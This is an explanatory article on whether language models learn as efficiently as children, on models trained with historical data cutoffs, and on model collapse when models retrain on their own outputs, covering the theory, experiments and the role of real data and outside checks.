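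Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test the models with written instructions instead of further training, but the models had seen too little text to learn from examples in a prompt. They cite research showing that the mechanism for this kind of learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times the data in the larger BabyLM track. A method that improves loss on small datasets may therefore not give a model some of the abilities that make large models useful.

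### Is the comparison with children fair?

The most common objection is that children inherit a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts with random parameters. If we count that inheritance as experience, people may not be so efficient. sdpmas replies that evolution mostly supplied the brain's architecture and learning settings, along with a little knowledge, such as that the world has three dimensions. Writing is also too recent for evolution to have given us much knowledge of it. This reply is weaker for grammar, because speech is much older than writing. Noam Chomsky has argued that children are born with constraints on which grammars they consider, and Bazin and colleagues find that the BabyLM results neither refute nor confirm his view.

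The small size of the genome limits what evolution could have passed on. Participants in the forum thread put it at about 1.5 gigabytes, or 12 billion bits, while an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. That leaves about one bit for every 8,000 connections, so the genome can't store a trained brain the way a file stores a trained model. It is more like the code that builds and trains a model, and a short program could be very good at learning. Children therefore probably inherit little specific knowledge, but they may still inherit a much better learning method. The comparison is supposed to detect better learning methods, so inheriting one doesn't make it unfair.

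A second objection is that counting only words understates a child's data, because children also see, hear and touch things, and sight alone delivers far more raw information than the words they hear. BabyLM tested this by letting teams train models on images with captions. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these models beat the organisers' baselines. This is weak evidence against the objection, because captioned photographs are very different from watching a cup fall while someone says "oops". Children born blind also learn to speak, which suggests that sight, at least, isn't necessary.

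Children also take part in conversations, where they can ask questions and adults can notice what they don't understand. BabyLM's interaction track allowed a larger model to teach a student model by correcting or scoring its writing. None of these students outperformed the models that only read text, according to Choshen and colleagues. Interaction may still matter, because few teams entered and a program that rewrites sentences is a poor substitute for a parent. Choshen and colleagues have merged the interaction and image tracks into the main ones, where teams can use images or a teacher within the word limit.

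Children may also use a lot of compute, and the Slowrun showed that compute can partly replace data. Choshen and colleagues chose not to limit compute partly because, by some estimates, the models are unlikely to use more than a child's brain does. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a five-year-old's brain has performed about 1.6 × 10²³, roughly 70 times as many as the 960-epoch Slowrun run. Most of those operations are for things other than language, but people may still need less data partly because they do so much processing for each word, as the Slowrun's models do.

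These objections probably don't remove the gap entirely, even if they all have some force. The Slowrun's 12.9-fold gain would close about one of the 3 or 4 orders of magnitude if it held at larger scales. But the objections make it hard to say how much of the rest of the gap comes from a better learning method.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Researchers can also remove everything written after a certain date from the training data. If the model then works out something that people discovered later, it can't simply be repeating an answer it has read.

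In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind for AGI. Researchers would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The cutoff year affects the difficulty. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that someone in a small closed room can't distinguish gravity from acceleration, and mathematicians had developed most of the geometry he would need. The model would have to put these together, which took Einstein several more years.

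Others have already built models with historical cutoffs. Michael Hla trained one on text from before 1900, which excludes both special relativity and quantum theory. Radford, Duvenaud and Levine trained another with a cutoff of 1930. Its training text includes both theories but not nuclear fission or electronic computers, so researchers could test whether the model can learn about fission or computers from a short explanation. The science writer Philip Ball wrote a feature on such models for *Nature*.

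The main danger is leakage, where later knowledge gets into the training text. A library may list a book under its original date of 1890 even though the scanned copy is a 1960 edition with a modern introduction. If one document in 10,000 is misdated this way, a collection of 50 million contains 5,000 that are too recent. Researchers can check for leaks by asking the model about later wars or inventions, but a model that fails those questions may still have been trained on a later physics textbook. Later ideas can also get in after the initial training if developers use examples written by modern people or models to teach the model to answer questions.

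A failure is also hard to interpret, because a model that doesn't find general relativity might have reasoned poorly or might have had too little training data. Much less text survives from before 1911 than exists today. Suppose a historical collection has 100 billion tokens and a modern one 10 trillion. By the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the smaller size alone raises the loss by about 0.25, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by 22%. Old text also comes mostly from scans, which contain errors, and a collection limited to English would leave out Einstein's papers, which he wrote in German.

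One way to separate these explanations is to train a second model of the same size on an equal amount of modern text. If the second model is equally bad at physics problems that both models have the background to solve, the shortage of text is probably the cause. The comparison isn't perfect, because modern text explains the same ideas more clearly and more often.

Successes must also be interpreted carefully, because the people running the test know the answer. If a model writes 10,000 speculative theories and a physicist picks the one that resembles general relativity, much of the success comes from the physicist's knowledge of the theory. A hint such as "consider whether gravity could be geometry" reveals even more of the answer. Researchers would have to fix the prompts and the number of attempts in advance. They would also need to test many discoveries, including some less famous than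 relativity, since one success could easily come from a leak or a lucky guess.

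## Training a model only on its own outputs

A closed loop is stricter than a historical cutoff because the model gets no outside data after the first round. Any later gain has to come from information already in the model. The experiment has five steps.

1. Train the first model on real data, keeping some of the data back for testing.
2. Have the model generate a new dataset, usually as large as the original.
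3. Train a successor on the generated dataset and nothing else.
4. Test the successor on the real data kept back in step 1, and examine what it generates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the successor as the new model, for as many rounds as the budget allows.

Outside information can easily enter the training loop. Training a large language model from scratch in every round is expensive, so researchers usually start each round from a model already trained on real text, and the new model keeps much of what the earlier one learned. Many researchers also prompt the model with a few words of real text. Both practices probably slow any decline.

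### What to measure after each round

Researchers don't agree on what model collapse means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Each definition requires a particular measurement.

| What to measure | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Loss on real data | Any rise; a large and rapid rise; or a rise without limit (three definitions) |
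| Loss on rare cases | The model can no longer handle them |
| Diversity of outputs | Variety shrinks toward zero; or distinct types of output vanish or blur together (two definitions) |
| Outputs unlike anything in the real data | They begin to appear |
| Loss after training on different amounts of data | Extra data helps less than it used to |

None of the eight definitions mentions scores on tasks such as answering exam questions. Most claims of progress toward AGI are based on such scores, so a self-training experiment should report them too.

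The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In one experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any rise in error. Another team concluded from the same chart that the model had not collapsed, because its error had stopped growing. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by choosing a definition before they run the loop and reporting the other measurements alongside it.

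### Why the best successor is a copy

Suppose a model could generate unlimited text and its successor could learn from all of it perfectly. The successor still wouldn't be any better, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) show in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Let Q be the probabilities that the model gives to different texts, and R the probabilities that the successor gives to them. The successor's average loss on the model's text is

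loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the model's text, or how unpredictable it is, and does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much R differs from Q. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The successor therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by copying its predecessor exactly.

This kind of training penalises a successor for correcting a mistake. Suppose a model predicts that a fair coin will land heads 70% of the time, and generates training data in which 70% of the flips are heads. A successor that copies the mistake has a loss of 0.611 on that data. A successor that predicts the correct 50% has a loss of 0.693, so training would push it back toward the mistake.

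The argument applies only when the successor imitates everything the model produces. If a program first removes the wrong answers, for instance, the successor learns from a different distribution of answers and could improve on the model.

### How a finite sample loses diversity

Real training loops use finite samples, so the successor can't even copy its predecessor exactly. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, there is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If that happens and she reweights the die to match those rolls, neither the new die nor any later die made the same way can land on 2.

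Zenil and colleagues measure diversity with the formula

V = 1 − Σ qᵢ²

where qᵢ is the probability of outcome i. V is the chance that two independent outputs differ, which is 5/6 for a fair die. Now suppose the model generates N outputs, and their frequencies become the successor's probabilities. Two outputs from the successor are then like two random picks from the N, where the same one can come up twice. That happens with probability 1/N, and then the outputs can't differ. Otherwise they are separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability V. The successor's expected diversity is therefore

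(1 − 1/N) × V

After t rounds, the fraction of the original diversity that remains is, on average, (1 − 1/N)^t. The table lists values of this fraction.

| Outputs per round (N) | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Rare outcomes disappear much sooner than overall diversity does. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10,000. More than a third of such outcomes would vanish in the first round, while overall diversity would fall by only 0.01%. Researchers therefore need to test rare cases separately.

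If N stays fixed, the model eventually produces only one outcome. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. An outcome that started at 1% therefore has a 1% chance of being the one that remains.

They also prove a similar result for models that fit a bell curve to their data. Over many rounds, the curve's variance shrinks to zero and its mean drifts away from the true value. The expected error grows without limit, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes entirely from the drifting mean. Someone who saw only the rising error might wrongly blame the loss of rare cases.

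Zenil and colleagues apply the diversity formula only to plain resampling. A language model, however, can write sentences it has never seen, so a sentence missing from one sample can still appear later. Developers can also generate millions of texts, and with samples that large the formula predicts almost no loss of overall diversity in ten rounds. If diversity does fall sharply, the cause is probably something other than resampling.

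### Errors that a bigger sample doesn't fix

Shumailov and colleagues identify two other sources of error. First, a model may be too simple for its data. If the data has two peaks, such as the heights of a group of toddlers and adults, a single bell curve will predict many people of in-between heights, however much data it is fitted to. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next bell curve can match the first one perfectly. Second, training may be imperfect. For example, a model may overfit its sample, and its successor then learns from the resulting mistakes.

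The way a model generates its outputs can also cause problems. Developers often make a model favour its more probable outputs, which tend to look better, for example by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the outputs are. Xie and Hu (2026) warn in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that this removes rare cases from the next training set.

A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives one word a probability of 10% and the only alternative 90%, the first word makes up 1.2% of the generated data. Even if the successor has a large enough sample to learn the 1.2% share exactly, the word's share falls to 0.015% when the successor generates text at the same temperature.

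### The first experiments

In the best-known experiment on language models, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They then trained a successor on that dataset and repeated the process for about ten rounds. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

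Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When training after the first round used no real data, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28, so the typical probability the model gave the right token fell from 5% to about 3.6%. But before any training on these articles, OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115, so the later models had still learned a lot about them from generated text.

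The outputs deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, with some confused dates. By the ninth round, the model was listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity roughly doubled.

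Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the study, perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so the error didn't grow without limit. The later models did collapse if new kinds of error are enough to count. Every round also used prompts from the real articles, so the process was never fully cut off from real data. A model that continued every prompt perfectly would have reproduced the original dataset.

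In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues ran a stricter loop with image models, training each successor from scratch. They used one type of model to generate faces and another to generate handwritten digits. They measured precision (how closely the generated images resemble real ones) and recall (how much of the variety of real images they cover), and both fell steadily. Faint cross-hatching on the faces became stronger with each round, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

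When the team made the models favour their more typical images, precision rose but recall fell even faster. The digits stayed legible, but the model ended up drawing almost the same ten digits over and over. Someone checking the images one at a time would have thought the model was doing well. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) also found that models of digits and celebrity photographs declined over five rounds of training only on their own outputs.

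### A test with larger language models

These experiments left open whether a more capable language model would do better. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo-2 models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. OLMo-2's training text is public, so the team could measure perplexity on the original data. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then continued training on them. It generated each text either without a prompt or from a prompt of 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

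The table gives the average score on six tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, and the perplexity on the original training text.

| Model | Real tokens in prompt | Average score, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 → 58.6 | 11.0 → 11.8 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 → 58.4 | 11.0 → 12.0 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 → 59.0 | 11.0 → 12.0 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.6 → 10.2 |
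| 13B | 3 | 65.3 → 63.1 | 9.6 → 10.1 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.6 → 10.1 |

The declines are small, and Nakamura and colleagues give no margins of error. But the average score fell in every round in all six cases, which would be unlikely if the changes were only noise. Perplexity was less consistent. Without a prompt, the 13B model's perplexity improved from 9.6 to 9.3 in the first round before getting worse.

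The team also tried filtering the generated text. The 7B model produced three times as much text as it needed, and the team kept the third it found most predictable, the middle third or the least predictable third. After one round, the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 before self-training. The first two filters may have prevented some of the damage, but none raised the score above its level before self-training. All three used the model's own probabilities, so they added no outside judgement.

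To check whether continued training on any text would have lowered the scores, the team trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text from the collection used in OLMo-2's second stage of training. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6, compared with 59.7 in the matching run on its own text. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3 with real text and fell to 64.5 with its own. The generated text therefore seems to have caused the decline.

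Falling text quality is a likely explanation for the decline. Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the 7B model's unprompted texts with real ones, and it chose the generated text 11% of the time in the first round and 1.4% in the third. Loss of diversity didn't explain the decline, because they found no consistent relationship between test scores and how similar the generated texts were to one another.

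The team concludes that this kind of collapse is inherent in simple self-training. Three rounds with two models is limited evidence for such a strong claim, and the team acknowledges that larger commercial models might behave differently. Still, the copying result gives no reason to expect that a larger model would improve under the same procedure.

### When the sampling software causes the damage

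The software that generates the text may have caused some reported cases of rapid collapse. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, ran closed loops with eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters in vLLM, a popular program. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number for every possible token, divides each token's probability by its number and picks the token with the highest result. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at a given position.

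For example, a token whose random number favors it at the fifth position will appear there in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the token more probable. If the researcher reuses the seed in the next round, the same token is favored again and appears even more often. In seven of the models, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell to between 4.5% and 38% in three rounds. When Liu and Han gave each text its own seed, the share stayed at about 98% or higher.

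Separate seeds didn't prevent every kind of damage. Three of the models became incoherent within three rounds even though almost all their four-word sequences were still unique. The incoherence showed up in perplexity but not in the diversity measure, because incoherent text can still be very diverse.

### Why an average over runs can mislead

Two runs of the same loop can end differently because generation and training both involve random choices. Suppose ten runs all start with a score of 80 and their average later falls to 50. Every run may have fallen to 50, or six may have stayed at 80 while four fell to 5, in which case no run is close to the average.

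Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found this kind of split in a related loop, where AI agents answer questions using stored notes and add their answers to the same store. Nine-tenths of the notes were false at the start. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false notes, 39 with mostly true ones, and 8 in between. Only 8.2% of the runs ended close to the average.

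Of the first 15 runs, 7 ended mostly false and 8 mostly true, which put the estimated chance of a bad outcome at 47%. The estimate rose to 79% as the team added more runs.

The models in this experiment were not retrained, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that retraining would produce the same split. An agent reads only a few notes at a time, so chance has a large effect on what it sees. Retraining uses a whole dataset, which should average out much of that randomness.

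Even in the simplest retraining loops, the average over runs can hide collapse. In the bell-curve loop, the average variance over all possible runs never changes. But with 100 samples per round, the typical run has lost more than 99.99% of its variance after 1,000 rounds, and a few runs with enormous variance keep the average up. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that such loops collapse with probability 1 unless the dataset grows fast enough or keeps the old data.

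*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by the probability that it happens in a single run. Developers of large models can usually afford only one run, so an average over many is of little use to them. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) similarly forecasts the chance that a model's coverage of rare cases will fall below a set fraction within a certain number of rounds.

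Estimating the probability that a run collapses takes more runs than most experiments include. If one run in five collapses on average, an experiment with five runs has a 33% chance of showing no collapse, and researchers would need 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Even if none of five runs collapses, the true rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

The runs also have to be independent. Chen and colleagues used the same 44 seeds for each of five models, and found that the five runs sharing a seed gave only as much information as 1.33 independent runs. Their 220 runs therefore gave about as much information as 59 independent ones.

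## Adding real data to the loop

Developers rarely throw away their training data when they train a new model, so a closed loop is an extreme case. Keeping some real data can prevent collapse even if the model, the way it generates text and the number of rounds stay the same. Experiments use three main set-ups.

- **Replacement** means training each successor only on the latest model's outputs, as in the closed loop.
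- **Accumulation** means keeping everything. Each round's outputs join the original real data and all the earlier outputs.
- **Mixing** means combining real data with the latest model's outputs at a fixed share, such as 10% real and 90% synthetic.

Under accumulation, the original data makes up half of the training set in the second round, a third in the third and a hundredth in the hundredth. Because this share keeps shrinking, one might expect accumulation only to delay collapse.

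### Why accumulation limits the error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved that collapse can be avoided in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions to noisy data. Earlier work had shown that under replacement the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They showed that under accumulation it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645) times the first model's error.

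The simplest case, estimating an average, shows where this number comes from. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 1,000 people and uses their average as her model. Her estimate is slightly off because of sampling, and we set its expected squared error to 1. She then generates 1,000 artificial heights centred on her estimate. Their average differs from her estimate by another sampling error of the same typical size.

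If she replaces the real heights with the artificial ones, the new error adds to the old one in full. Independent squared errors add up on average, so the total is 2 after two rounds and n after n rounds. If she keeps all the data, the 1,000 new heights are only 1/n of the total in round n. They move the average by 1/n of their own error, which adds 1/n² to the squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

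which approaches π²/6 however long she continues.

The table gives the expected squared error for this example and three variations. In the third column, she discards all the old data each round but generates a new set as large as the accumulated one. Each round then adds 1/n to the error, and the total grows slowly but without limit. In the fifth column, she accumulates data but uses a random sample of only 1,000 heights each round. In the last column, she mixes 100 newly measured heights with 900 artificial ones.

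| Round | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation | Accumulation, fixed-size sample | Mixing, 10% new real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 2.65 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 2.90 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 2.93 | 5.3 |

The fixed-size sample matters because accumulation takes a lot of compute. Over ten rounds, accumulation processes 55 datasets' worth of examples, compared with ten for replacement. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers a fixed compute budget, where a developer can't train on everything. In the height example, a fixed budget raises the limit on the error from 1.645 to about 2.93, but the error still doesn't grow forever.

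None of these loops does better than using the real data alone. Someone who used only the original 1,000 heights would keep an error of 1. In the mixing column, the researcher has measured 10,900 real heights by round 100, and averaging those alone would give an error of about 0.09 instead of 5.3.

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, when the datasets are large. Their proof assumes that the model has the right form for the data. It also assumes that the model generates only the outputs, while the inputs come from a known distribution in every round. This second assumption doesn't hold for a language model that writes whole documents.

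### Experiments on stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser's team tested whether the result holds for neural networks by training language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size. The team then trained a new model from scratch, either on that collection alone or on the original stories plus every collection generated so far.

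With replacement, the loss on test stories rose for every model size and temperature the team tried. By the eighth round, the largest model was writing nonsense such as "Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. The extra data alone doesn't explain the difference. When the team enlarged the purely synthetic dataset to match the accumulated one, the loss still rose, though more slowly. This result agrees with the third column of the table.

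The data is "real" only in a loose sense, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. But the stories came from outside the loop and were much better than anything the small models could write. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping a good outside source, even if people didn't write it.

The results for other kinds of data were less uniform. A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules got much worse in its first round of replacement and then changed little, while accumulation kept its loss roughly constant over eight rounds. For a model that generates faces, the error rose even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear, which is a partial collapse if collapse is judged by the loss of rare cases. Gerstgrasser and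 colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with a different image model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation, and they could not explain the discrepancy.

### How 1% synthetic data could still do harm

Researchers disagree about how serious collapse is, as *When Models Don't Collapse* points out. *Strong Model Collapse*, a 2024 paper by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, contrasts most sharply with the accumulation results. *ForTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites it as finding that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models or datasets don't reliably prevent it.

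Both results can be right, because they can involve different assumptions about the synthetic data. Suppose the heights come from two sources. Of every 100 heights, 99 are real and one comes from a faulty model whose average is too high by one standard deviation. The combined average is then too high by 0.01 standard deviations, however many heights there are. With N heights the expected squared error is

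1/N + 0.0001

With 10,000 heights, the error is 0.0002. With a million, it is about 0.0001, so a hundred times as much data only halves the error. Without the faulty source, the same increase would have cut the error to a hundredth.

In the regression loop, by contrast, the synthetic data comes from models trained on the same growing supply of data. If every round uses ten times as many examples, the first model is more accurate, so the synthetic data it generates is too, and the final error is a tenth as large. The synthetic data therefore doesn't put a lower limit on the final error.

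The two sides also define collapse differently. In their theory, Gerstgrasser's team counts an error as collapse only if it grows without limit, so an error that levels off does not count. If collapse instead means that extra data no longer helps, the model with 1% faulty data had collapsed.

Real training data probably has some of both. A developer can generate new synthetic text with her best model, but text that weaker models wrote in 2023 stays on the web with its errors. Accumulation would then keep errors from growing without bound over repeated training, but the old text could still limit how much the developer gains from a larger dataset.

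### One real example in every round

A 2026 result suggests that a loop needs hardly any real data. In *Lost in Retraining*, a preprint later published in *Physical Review Letters*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the bell curve, coin flips and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. In each round, the model generates M examples, and the researcher refits it by choosing the parameters that make those examples most probable. With nothing else in the loop, the model always collapses. Adding even one new example from the real source each round can prevent this, however large M is.

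One real example among a million has almost no effect in a single round, but the random drift that causes collapse is also tiny when M is large. The pull of the real example and the variance of the drift both shrink in proportion to 1/M, so increasing M slows them equally and leaves the final balance between them unchanged.

Avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't make the model accurate. The team's formula gives the long-run probability of each possible model as proportional to

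e^(−2m D)

where m is the number of real examples per round and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the real source. For a fair coin and one real flip per round, the formula makes every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. A model that should predict 50% is as likely to predict a number near 3% as one near 50%. With 100 real flips per round, it would be between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

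Rare cases do worse. If an outcome has a true probability of 1% and the loop gets one real example per round, the same formula implies that the model would put that probability below 0.1% about 89% of the time. The model hasn't permanently collapsed, because the outcome can return when it appears in the real data, but a test at a random moment would usually find it nearly gone. The balance also takes on the order of M rounds to develop, so with a million examples per round, a ten-round experiment would show neither the collapse nor the real data's effect in preventing it.

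King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) states that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but according to the preprint, the effect depends on the model and the source of the outside data. The preprint also reports that a prior, an initial assumption about the parameters that the researcher includes in every fit, can prevent collapse without any real data. However, the Poisson model still collapsed to zero with the prior the team tested, and only outside data prevented this.

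Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes. According to King's College London, the published version adds evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and the team hopes to test larger ones.

### Training less on predictable text

Another 2026 study, in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, changes how the model learns instead of adding more real data. Its method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores every token in the training text to which the model already gives a high probability, such as more than 90%. Parker (2026) reports in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* that models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse.

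The reasoning is that a model's own outputs are more predictable to it than other text, so skipping the most predictable tokens removes more of the synthetic text than of the real text. The developer doesn't need to know which is which. In a simulation with a bell curve, a suitable cut-off for skipping slowed the loss of variance, but one slightly too low could make the variance grow without limit.

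Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on two language models with about a billion parameters each, from the LLaMA and Gemma families. At each of six stages, the newest model rewrote the whole previous dataset, and the team added a batch of new real text. The real share fell from 100% to about a sixth. This fits none of the three standard set-ups, because the loop received new real text but didn't preserve the old real text in its original form.

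The figure of 2.3 comes from questions about facts in the first batch of text, which LLaMA rewrote at every stage. Accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training, and after about three rewritings with the new method. The ratio therefore compares the number of rewritings before accuracy fell that far, which isn't quite the same as how much synthetic data a model can tolerate. The preprint's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times instead.

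The results on broader tests are less impressive. After training on Wikipedia articles, LLaMA's average score fell from 65.9% to 59.4% over the six stages with ordinary training, and from 67.8% to 61.1% with truncated cross-entropy. The new method scored higher from the first stage, when all the data was real, but its scores then fell about as much. On a second dataset, which included mathematics and common-sense questions, LLaMA's average fell by 5.1 points with the new method and 5.8 with ordinary training. The method seems to preserve some facts for longer, but much of its advantage may come from better training in general.

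### How fast the real share can shrink

Zenil and colleagues give a condition for how much real data a loop needs when the amount varies from round to round. Let P be the true distribution of the data, Qₜ the model's distribution after t rounds, and αₜ the real share in the next round. If each successor exactly reproduces the mixture it trains on, then

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by 1 − αₜ. With 10% real data, for example, 90% of the gap remains after one round and 81% after two. The fraction that remains after t rounds is

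βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁)

If no round uses only real data, this fraction falls to zero exactly when the sum of the real shares over all rounds is infinite. This is the grounding condition, and it allows the real share to shrink to zero, provided it doesn't shrink too fast.

Suppose the share of real data is 1/(t + 2), so it starts at a half and then falls to a third, a quarter and so on. These shares have an infinite sum. After t steps, the fraction of the initial error that remains is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 1/(t + 1), so the initial error shrinks toward zero.

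Now suppose the share is 1/(t + 2)², so it starts at a quarter and falls to a ninth and a sixteenth. These shares add up to only about 0.645. The remaining fraction is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which simplifies to

βₜ = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

This approaches one half, so half of the initial error remains forever even though every round includes some real data.

| Rounds | Error left with a constant 10% share | Error left with a share of 1/(t + 2) | Error left with a share of 1/(t + 2)² |
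|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 35% | 9% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The calculation leaves out the new errors that each round of training introduces. For finite samples, Zenil's team adds a second condition, that the number of real examples per round must keep growing. Together, the two conditions are enough to remove the error in this model. A loop with 10,000 examples and a real share of 1% has 100 real examples, and later rounds would need more. The coin that gets one real flip per round doesn't meet the second condition, and its predictions never settle.

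Models also make errors that larger samples don't fix. This may be why Xie and Hu's conclusion seems stricter. They conclude that mixing is safe only while the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task. If each round adds a lot of new error, a tiny share of real data can't correct it fast enough.

P in the formula is also the true distribution, but a developer has only a finite dataset. Adding the same dataset in every round moves the model toward that dataset, including its gaps and mistakes. New data can correct these only if it contains information the model lacks. A million more news reports about the same football match would be real data but would add very little information.

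### What a tester has to report about data

Two experiments with the same share of real data may not be comparable. Suppose two teams each run ten rounds with a million documents per round, 10% of them real. One team uses the same 100,000 real documents every round, and the other uses 100,000 new ones. Both would report 10%, but the second loop has received ten times as many different real documents. A tester should report the number of real examples in each round, how many of them are new, and what happens to the data from earlier rounds.

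The tester should also report any real data that entered through a pre-trained starting model or through prompts. If the supposedly real data came from another model, as in TinyStories, the tester should name that model.

The report should also give the training set size and the compute used in each round, since accumulation increases both. Other researchers can then check whether a gain came from retained data or from more training.

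The most informative control is a model trained on all the real data from the experiment and nothing else, with the same total compute. If the model from the loop doesn't beat it, the synthetic data added nothing, even if performance stayed stable for a hundred rounds.

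## Adding an outside check to the loop

Real data can keep a loop stable, but the later models in those experiments seldom beat a model trained on the real data alone. Some systems improve by training on their own outputs because an outside check, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game, determines which outputs are good.

Zenil and colleagues distinguish three kinds of loop. In a copying loop, each new model learns to reproduce its predecessor's output, so at best it equals that predecessor. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may generate almost all the data, but a rule, test or measurement determines what counts as success. In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system writes down an explicit hypothesis, such as an equation or a program, and derives consequences that its data did not contain. Observations or formal checks then determine which of the competing hypotheses to keep.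 For example, a system might work out an equation for a comet's orbit and predict where a telescope will find the comet next year.

Any of these loops could use the same neural network. The share of synthetic data therefore doesn't show which kind of loop a developer is running, and it can approach 100% in a loop that keeps improving.

### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without studying any human games. Its neural network began with random parameters. For any position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, AlphaZero uses these estimates to search through possible continuations, and the search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network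 to predict both the result and the moves the search selected, which makes the next search better.

AlphaZero trained on games it played against itself, but the rules of chess determined who won. If the network overrated queen sacrifices, it lost games, and training on those losses corrected the estimate. A successor trained only to copy AlphaZero's moves from before that correction would have kept making the same sacrifices.

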